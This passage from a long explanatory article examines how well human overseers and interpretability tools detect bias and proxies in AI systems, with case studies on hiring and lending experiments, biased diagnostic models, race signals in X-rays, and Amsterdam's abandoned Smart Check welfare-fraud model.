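Professionals who worked alone did about as well as those with AI, and no better than picking applicants at random. The systems were evaluated on the same people they were trained on, so their advantage is probably exaggerated. Still, the professionals would have earned the most by following the discriminatory system's recommendations, whether they knew it or not.

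### Separate results for gender and nationality

Working alone, the professionals tended to favor women over men and Germans over Italians when the applicants were otherwise similar. When bankers were analyzed separately, they showed no significant preference by gender or nationality. Italian professionals also showed no significant preference by nationality.

With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory system, it turned into a preference for men, according to the conference paper. The detailed results in the longer report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), show a weaker effect, with a smaller bias against men overall and a reversal among male professionals. In both accounts, the discriminatory system shifted decisions toward men.

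The discriminatory system made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair system did not remove German professionals' preference for Germans. It ignored nationality, but the people using it could still see each applicant's nationality and act on it.

The researchers also tested whether a fair system could help a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a recruiter hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better, and her true score is 7 to his 6. With an accurate system, the recruiter sees that she is only 1 point better and hires the man. Without it, the recruiter might misjudge her score as 8 and his as 5, and hire her. But in the experiment, the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

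### What the professionals gave as reasons

The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One German banker found a decision based partly on nationality and gender "absolutely understandable" from a statistical point of view, and said a bank exists "to make money, not to help people." Others said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy.

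Many of them rejected advice because they thought they could judge a person's circumstances better than a system could, especially in an interview. They also believed that the AI scored each characteristic separately, whereas they considered how the characteristics fitted together. The display had encouraged this belief by presenting a more complicated model as a column of separate grades. Several wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

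Such accounts may not show what drove people's choices. In the main experiment, professionals who said they had relied on the AI were not significantly more likely to have followed it.

### Doctors and a model that responded to age

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Their hospitals were in 13 US states (PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). For each patient with respiratory failure, they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

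HealthDay (2023) reports that each clinician saw nine cases, including two without AI to establish a baseline. Six cases came with an AI model's rating, three from reasonably accurate models and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

The researchers randomly chose half of the clinicians to also see an explanation, a heatmap laid over the chest X-ray that marked the areas with the most influence on the model. For an accurate model, the heatmap could highlight the diseased part of a lung. For the model that responded to age, it highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a clue to a patient's age but not to pneumonia.

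| AI advice | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73% |
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | 75.9% |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | 61.7% |

Without heatmaps, the biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the accurate models raised it. Heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover from the drop, even when the colored areas lay outside the lungs. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both how a heatmap works and what a particular one means.

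The clinicians saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to discover a pattern such as "everyone over 80 has pneumonia" from the ratings alone. The researchers also did not compare the biased models with equally inaccurate models whose mistakes followed no pattern. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that clinicians accepted bad advice, but not that advice biased by age is harder to reject than other bad advice.

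Other medical experiments cast doubt on how much experience or explanations help. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding this explanation was not significant. Neither study tested bias against a group of patients.

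### Not seeing the bias, deferring to it or sharing it

An overseer may let a biased recommendation through because they don't see the bias, because they see it but defer to the system or their employer, or because they share it and think the recommendation is right. Better training and clearer displays mainly help overseers who don't see the bias.

The clinician study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because accuracy would fall under each of them. A doctor who followed the AI and diagnosed pneumonia in an 82-year-old may have overlooked the highlighted bones, noticed them but trusted the AI anyway, or already thought pneumonia likely at that age.

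In the JRC experiment, the professionals rated the discriminatory system about as fair as the fair one, even though the researchers had disclosed the bias and the grades showed it. Lack of information therefore can't be the main problem there. Some may have forgotten the warning, and others may have thought it fair to use gender if that improved predictions, but the ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

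To find out whether the professionals shared the bias, the researchers had asked about their preferences before showing them any applicants. Asked to name a preferred type, 51% chose men and 60% chose Germans, and these preferences influenced their later choices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the discriminatory system more often when it agreed with them. But that could happen even if the system influenced everyone equally, as with these two imaginary recruiters:

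| Recruiter's own preference | Chooses the man when alone | Chooses the man when the AI recommends him |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 65% |
| Women | 40% | 45% |

The first recruiter agrees with the AI more often, but the AI moved both recruiters by 5 points. The experiment's results were similar. The professionals' preferences mattered about as much with the discriminatory system as without it, so the system's bias seems to have added to whatever bias they already had.

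Shared bias also cannot explain why Italian professionals chose fewer Italians with the discriminatory system, since they had shown no such bias when working alone. They may have deferred to the grades without thinking of this as discrimination. It is unclear whether this shift was larger among Italians or Germans, because Gaudeul and colleagues describe it both ways in different passages.

Studies that Gaudeul and colleagues summarize offer some support for each explanation. Jussupow and colleagues (2021) found that only evaluators aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased system. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024) found that people who followed a biased algorithm did not necessarily feel guilty, perhaps because they placed the responsibility on whoever had told them to use it. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers followed AI advice when it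 matched their professional intuition.

The EDPS paper points out that overseers may also defer because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct.

### From single decisions to a list of variables

The recruiters, bankers and clinicians all reviewed recommendations one case at a time. Someone who reviews a list of variables before a model goes into use has no recommendation to defer to. The reviewer also sees no applicants, so has less opportunity to favor people like themselves.

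The JRC experiment provides no evidence about whether professionals can detect proxies, because the discriminatory system used gender and nationality openly. The clinicians' task was closer to detecting proxies, since bone density was a proxy for age. A reviewer might have questioned a variable called "bone density" on a list, but the clinicians had to recognize it from colors on an X-ray.

One lesson that probably carries over is that knowing a profession doesn't mean knowing how models go wrong. A doctor may recognize pneumonia well without suspecting that a model can infer age from bones, and a loan officer may understand borrowers without knowing which purchases predict race.

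Identifying a problem does not ensure that anyone will act on it. Professionals in the JRC interviews deferred to their employers, and some banks in Black and colleagues' study would not give up any accuracy to reduce a disparity. Proxies can therefore remain in the model even when a reviewer has a high hit rate.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring and credit assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, respond to anomalies and decide not to use the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically.

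Article 14 does not require any particular kind of explanation, such as a heatmap. Article 10 comes closer to requiring a review of variables, because providers of high-risk systems must examine their datasets for bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Recruiters and bankers will therefore come under Article 14 before many doctors do. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated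 means.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, give three arguments that human oversight makes decisions fairer: people may catch errors and bias, the law can hold them responsible but not an AI system, and they can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may trust the AI too much or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but still consider the extra safeguard preferable from a regulator's point of view.

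The experiments mainly weaken the argument that people will catch bias. They also complicate the argument about empathy, because overseers who are free to consider someone's circumstances are also free to favor people of their own nationality. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how much bias an overseer catches. But it is unfair to blame an overseer who had no realistic chance of noticing the problem, and the EDPS paper warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

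Critics want evidence that oversight works in practice. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that without continuous assessment, oversight may fail to protect people and could make the effects on them worse. Corrêa and colleagues also criticize the AI Act for not addressing oversight by whole organizations or how long oversight should last.

The JRC researchers recommend setting clear rules for overriding AI, reviewing the overrides, and monitoring the decisions that people and AI produce together, because a bias against Italians may show only across many decisions.

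## Hidden signals in images and text

Reviewers can judge a list of variables by their names, but a model that works from an X-ray or a biography finds its own patterns in the pixels or words, and nobody writes those patterns down. In the mugshot study, researchers had to generate pairs of faces before people could name even one such pattern. Software can help by highlighting part of an image or describing a component inside the model. How much this helps depends on whether people can interpret the output and know what to look for.

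### Race in X-rays and scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists widely assume don't reveal it. Their three main collections contained chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients. They studied Asian, Black and white patients and left out Native American and Hispanic patients because the samples were too small or the records inconsistent.

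They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the same collection as the training images and 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospitals. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks were predicting race from known differences between groups, such as average body weight, average bone density or rates of some diseases. They tried to predict race from these facts without the image, or removed the suspected clue from the image.

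| What the model could use | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays of patients with no abnormal findings | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, removed | 0.94–0.96 |

Models trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also did well, so the networks were not simply recognizing where a patient had been treated.

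However, a model trained on a dataset with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Disease may have contributed after all, or the balanced dataset may have been too small to train an equally good model. The checks also used crude summaries such as body-mass index, which is a single number, while an X-ray shows the shape of the ribs and where fat and muscle lie. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such features could be partly responsible. That would resemble the earlier calculation, in which hundreds of weak clues together identified a person's group.

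### What survived when the images got worse

A hospital could not remove the information about race by covering one part of the image. The researchers divided chest X-rays into a grid of nine squares and found that a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. When they used heatmaps to find the areas that most influenced the prediction and covered them, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

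Lowering the image quality did not remove the signal either. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the model did better than chance. Adding noise reduced the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring to 0.64–0.72.

The research team also used filters to separate images into coarse shapes and fine texture. The model still performed well with only the fine texture, even though the team's radiologists could not tell that these images were X-rays.

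People plainly can't do what the model does with the filtered images, but the evidence about people is much weaker for ordinary X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues write that clinical experts often cannot identify race, but they report no test in which radiologists tried to do so from X-rays. Their claim is based on what radiologists generally believe about their own abilities. Testing radiologists would be easy and would produce the hit rate and false-alarm rate that the study lacks.

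Other studies have found a weaker signal. Earlier work by Jabbour and colleagues, using X-rays from 1,296 patients, obtained an AUC of only 0.66 for race. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the way Jabbour's team reused a model trained on other collections may have lowered the figure. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports on models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the models were predicting race indirectly, through other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The ultrasound and X-ray findings are compatible, since a chest X-ray may contain more information about race than a heart ultrasound.

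### From recognizing race to using it

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race. A hospital would train a network to find disease, and that network might not use race even if it could have learned to detect it. Similarly, machine-learning models for mortgages could have reconstructed race, but most of their advantage seemed to come from other sources.

A made-up example shows why it matters. Suppose that doctors recorded a disease in 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and that the groups are equally large. A certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common among people with a recorded diagnosis as among people without one. The model multiplies the odds of disease by four when it finds the shadow:

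Model that recognizes group A: 0.10 / 0.90 × 4 = 0.44, or a 31% chance of disease

Model that recognizes group B: 0.30 / 0.70 × 4 = 1.71, or a 63% chance

Model that can't tell the groups apart: 0.20 / 0.80 × 4 = 1, or a 50% chance

A model that used group membership would give patients from different groups very different results for the same shadow. If the disease really is three times as common in group B, this makes the model more accurate. But if doctors had been missing cases in group A, the model would miss them too, and a test against the doctors' records would count those mistakes as correct.

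There is some reason to worry about real models. Gichoya and colleagues cite a finding by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues that chest X-ray models wrongly labeled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. Gichoya and colleagues infer that diagnostic models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognize race. That inference goes further than their evidence, because their own study did not measure disparities in diagnosis, and a model can make more mistakes about one group for other reasons, such as worse records.

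Testing directly whether a model uses a proxy is harder with images than with tables. Wu and Xiao could replace a simulated patient's four proxy values with those of the other group and see the language model's choice change. Nobody can do the same with an X-ray without knowing which pixels to change.

*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Vital signs are basic measurements such as pulse and temperature, and a reviewer who found them on a list of medical variables would have good reason to approve them. This result is again about what a model can learn, so it leaves open whether diagnostic models rely on that information.

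Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers could make an imaging model "colorblind" by deleting features, because the signal is so hard to isolate. They recommend that developers check how models perform for each racial group, and that imaging datasets record patients' self-reported race to make this possible. Their approach relies on testing outcomes rather than on a person looking for the proxy.

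### Models that relied on a tag, a stripe or a blur

Race in X-rays is an extreme case because nobody knows what the signal looks like. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the signals themselves, so they knew exactly what a reviewer should find. None of the signals stood for a protected attribute. But a model that relies on a hospital's tag could easily disadvantage that hospital's patients, and reviewers would need the same explanation tools to detect it.

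The researchers used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The task for the hand X-rays was to place each child in one of five stages of growth. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every image from the second stage, pre-puberty, and trained a model on the altered set. They trained other models on images with vertical stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a model relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that the model had placed in a different class. They counted the model as defective if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the signal, and as normal if no signal moved more than 10% of the images.

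They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heatmaps** are colored overlays like those the clinicians saw on chest X-rays.
- **Concept scores** measure how strongly the model responds to an idea that the reviewer chooses, such as "hospital tag". The reviewer supplies example images, and the software works out how the model represents what they share. The method in this study is called TCAV.
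- **Training-image rankings** list the training images that most affected the model's result for a given image.

All three depend on the reviewer's choices. A heatmap can highlight a tag only if the reviewer opens an image that has one. A reviewer who uses concept scores has to think to test for tags. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they could not tell the defective model's scores from the normal model's. A ranking reveals the tag only if the reviewer picks a tagged image and notices that the top-ranked training images have tags too.

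Adebayo and colleagues also considered software that proposes its own concepts by cutting images into segments. The software separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Two hundred people decide whether to use a model

The researchers next asked 200 people to judge a model that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw one of the three kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers also told some participants, chosen at random, that the model might rely on irrelevant signals.

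| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Defective model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Median recommendation, from 1 to 5.*

No explanation brought the median rating for the defective model below the neutral 3 among people who had not been told about the signal, and only concept scores did so among people who had. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the signal is unknown, and that only concept scores help when it is known and visible.

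Among people who had not been told, all three explanations lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the differences from the control group were statistically significant. But the training-image ranking also lowered the normal model's rating, so the participants who saw it weren't distinguishing good models from bad ones.

The success of concept scores is also less clear than it looks. Among people who saw them, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the defective one. Among those who had also been warned about possible signals, the medians were 3 and 2, so the gap was still one point. The warning may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the two models apart, though medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could have hidden a real improvement.

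These were also people judging dogs. A radiologist who knows that hospitals mark their X-rays might have suspected a tag without being told.

### Heatmaps that highlight signals the model ignores

A reviewer who sees a bright patch over a hospital tag on a heatmap will probably conclude that the model uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested this inference by giving images with added tags to normal models, which did not rely on tags. They measured how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Identical images score 1, and two random images score well below 0.1. The table gives results for SmoothGrad, the heatmap method that participants saw.

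| Images | Model that relied on the tag | Model that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For knees and dogs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. With a simpler heatmap method, the dog model that ignored the tag scored higher than the one that relied on it (0.76 versus 0.71). A reviewer who rejected every model with a highlighted tag would catch most of the models that relied on the tag, but would also reject many that ignored it.

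One possible reason is that some heatmap methods respond partly to the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues cite research showing that certain methods produce nearly the same heatmap regardless of what the network's later layers do. A tag with sharp edges could then stand out however the model reaches its decision. Concept scores were less prone to this mistake.

Blurred backgrounds caused the opposite problem. Heatmaps for models that relied on the blur scored only 0.13 to 0.35 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, so even a reviewer who suspected the blur could easily have missed that the models relied on it. Concept scores also failed to detect this reliance.

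### Removing gender from a text classifier

People did much better in a study of text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning either profession or gender. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

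The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million parameters. Such a model represents a text as long lists of numbers. The individual numbers, which researchers call neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of features that are easier to interpret:

Internal activity = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error

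Each v is a feature, and each f is how active that feature is in a given text. In this study the autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the list had numbers, but only a few were active at a time. The error is whatever the features don't capture, which was between 1% and 15% of the variation in the original numbers.

Marks and colleagues estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance, and selected the 67 with the largest estimated effects. For each of these, they looked at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed when they removed it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the person's profession, including features that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies, and set those 55 to zero. They then retrained the edited classifier on the original data.

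| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman". A classifier that ignored gender would score 50%. Because the four groups are the same size, these figures also reveal how it treated people who fit the stereotype and people who didn't:

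Accuracy for male professors and female nurses = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50

Accuracy for female professors and male nurses = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50

The original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the people who fit the stereotype and 24.5% of those who didn't. Removing the features changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%. After retraining, they were 95.1% and 91.1%, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the retraining data.

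To check their own judgment, the researchers also tried removing the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy. They identified these using gender labels instead of by reading about the features. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst-served group was only 62.9%. Human judgment therefore did at least as well as a selection based on data that reviewers often lack.

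### Judging a short list and searching for a signal

The gender experiment succeeded partly because the software showed people each feature's typical passages and words, so they could form an opinion about what it represented. A heatmap shows only a location, so the clinicians who saw highlighted bones on a chest X-ray also had to work out that bones could reveal age. For race in X-rays, there is no particular location to show.

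Marks and colleagues also had an easier task than the people who judged the dog model. The software had already gathered the most influential features into a list of 67, so the researchers only had to decide whether each was relevant. Participants in the dog study had to notice the stripe and realize that the model was using it before they could make the easy judgment that it had nothing to do with a dog's breed.

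A reviewer can, in principle, judge whether a feature is relevant without knowing which bias to look for, and Marks and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method. But they did the judging themselves, and they knew what to expect because they had built the training data around gender. A stronger test would give the same 67 features to people who knew only that the classifier separated professors from nurses.

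That test would still not give a bank a useful false-alarm rate. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67 features, so a reviewer who flagged everything would have agreed with them 82% of the time. A typical list of credit variables is likely to contain a far higher share of harmless ones.

Relevance is also unusually easy to judge when the only choice is between professors and nurses. In lending, a feature that responded to mentions of part-time work could both be relevant to repayment and reveal an applicant's sex. No matter how clearly the software described that feature, reviewers would face the same problem as with income or a college.

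### Later work on readable features

Researchers have since repeated the profession test with other ways of finding features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used a statistical method that needs less computation and achieved comparable accuracy. People still identified the gender features by hand. The paper's experiments as a whole included models with up to 9 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Pythia-70M. This makes it more plausible that the approach could work on larger models, although reviewers may then have more features to read.

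Some gender information may never appear in the list of features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes autoencoders trained to pick up rare concepts. On the same set of biographies, they found additional features that accounted for part of an ordinary autoencoder's error term. Using these autoencoders to remove features raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7%. The researchers chose the features automatically, so the result measures the tool's performance, not human judgment. But it shows that a reviewer could judge every listed feature correctly and still fail to remove some of the gender information.

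Removing a feature can also fail because the remaining ones carry the same information, as with the two overlapping grocery variables. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, studied image models that base their decisions on a list of readable concepts. A bird expert might delete "beach" and "grass" from such a list because the background shouldn't determine the species. But other concepts may still reflect the background, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted ones may perform badly without them. Enouen and Galhotra therefore use the expert's choices to retrain the model, giving more weight to images that break the pattern, such as a waterbird on grass. This improved accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 26% over the original model.

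Researchers also disagree about whether reviewers need autoencoders. Marks and colleagues found essentially none of the individual neurons interpretable and stopped trying to use them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier research assumed. The neurons they selected usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but better than a keyword search. These neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behavior in altered models. Detecting harmful text is a different task from detecting a proxy, so these results don't show whether neurons would have worked for the nurses and professors.

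A newer approach translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the model being described could infer it from context.

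This could help a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for, because a description might mention gender without anyone asking about it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not directly whether descriptions are true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check important findings by other methods. As with race in X-rays, a description that mentions gender also shows only that the model has recognized it, not that the model uses it.

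Two leading research groups have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific problems, a change described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Nanda, Engels and colleagues. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Marital status and occupation were named as stand-ins for sex in GPT-5's written reasoning, but a reviewer can't count on finding proxies named in a later model's.

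Lindsey reports that translating models' internal activity into text has gone better than fully explaining how they work. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If a tool's output described a loan applicant as "probably a woman", a lender would have good reason to run a statistical test, but the lender would need that test even if the output never mentioned gender.

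## Amsterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. It used 15 variables, which anyone could read. The city tried to keep proxies off the list, then tested the model on real applicants and abandoned it in November 2023. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in June 2025 from the city's documents, several versions of the model, and results that the city calculated for them.

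### What the model had to predict

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding errors.

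The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", not whether it was fraudulent. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in practice. Sennay Ghebreab, whose Civic AI Lab was among the outside groups the city says it consulted, warns that such labels can also carry over caseworkers' past mistakes about an ethnic group.

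Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes several human checks after that step, as well as training to prevent excessive trust in the model. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for similar measures.

### Who removed which variables

The city left out gender and nationality. It also left out postal codes because they were a likely proxy. It kept variables such as previous benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The register also mentions income and housing.

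City staff made some of the cuts after presenting the plan in the fall of 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's feedback led them to shorten the list and drop variables that could introduce bias, such as age. The council still opposed the project, writing in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also wrote that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

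The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought its problems were fundamental and couldn't be fixed.

### The first model's mistakes

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

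| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

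The last row points the other way, since a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong. Both can be true because the data labeled more of the non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating:

Non-Dutch: 1 − 17.7 / 43.9 = 60%

Dutch: 1 − 13.7 / 25.9 = 47%

That difference may reflect real errors in applications, biased labels, or both, so the gap in wrongful flags doesn't prove that the model discriminated by proxy. But the model had no nationality column, so it could flag 53% of one group and 35% of the other only if its variables differed between the groups, individually or in combination. The reviewers had therefore left information about nationality in the list of variables. Lighthouse Reports measured the bias of the whole model and did not trace it to particular variables.

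The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organizations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### A correction that named no proxy

The city then changed how much each training case counted. Suppose past investigations had labeled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as investigation-worthy. The city could count cases like this:

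| | Labeled worthy | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Western | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Applicants without the label get the reverse treatment, so that half of each group ends up with the label. A variable that predicted the label only through nationality would then no longer predict it. The city could reduce the bias this way without working out which variables were proxies.

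In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still says the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

The correction covered only nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not tested for bias against parents; Lighthouse Reports found it later. De Zwart warned the city that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to those in certain postal codes.

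### What happened in the pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 incoming applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from April through July according to the register, but from June through August according to Lighthouse Reports. The table shows which group was wrongly flagged more often at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
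|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would make sense for a model trained on data in which most people had the label. The city could have raised the threshold, but it is unclear whether that would have fixed the reversed bias.

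Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men (15%) and 146 women (18.3%), or 22% more:

Difference: 18.3 − 15.0 = 3.3 points

Standard error: √(0.15 × 0.85 / 800 + 0.183 × 0.817 / 800) = 1.9 points

On these assumptions, the difference is only 1.7 standard errors. The gap by nationality may be more reliable, since Lighthouse Reports calls it substantial. Reweighting may also have overcorrected for nationality once a new set of people applied, and the result for parents shows that reweighting could shift other gaps.

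Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Competing readings of the failure

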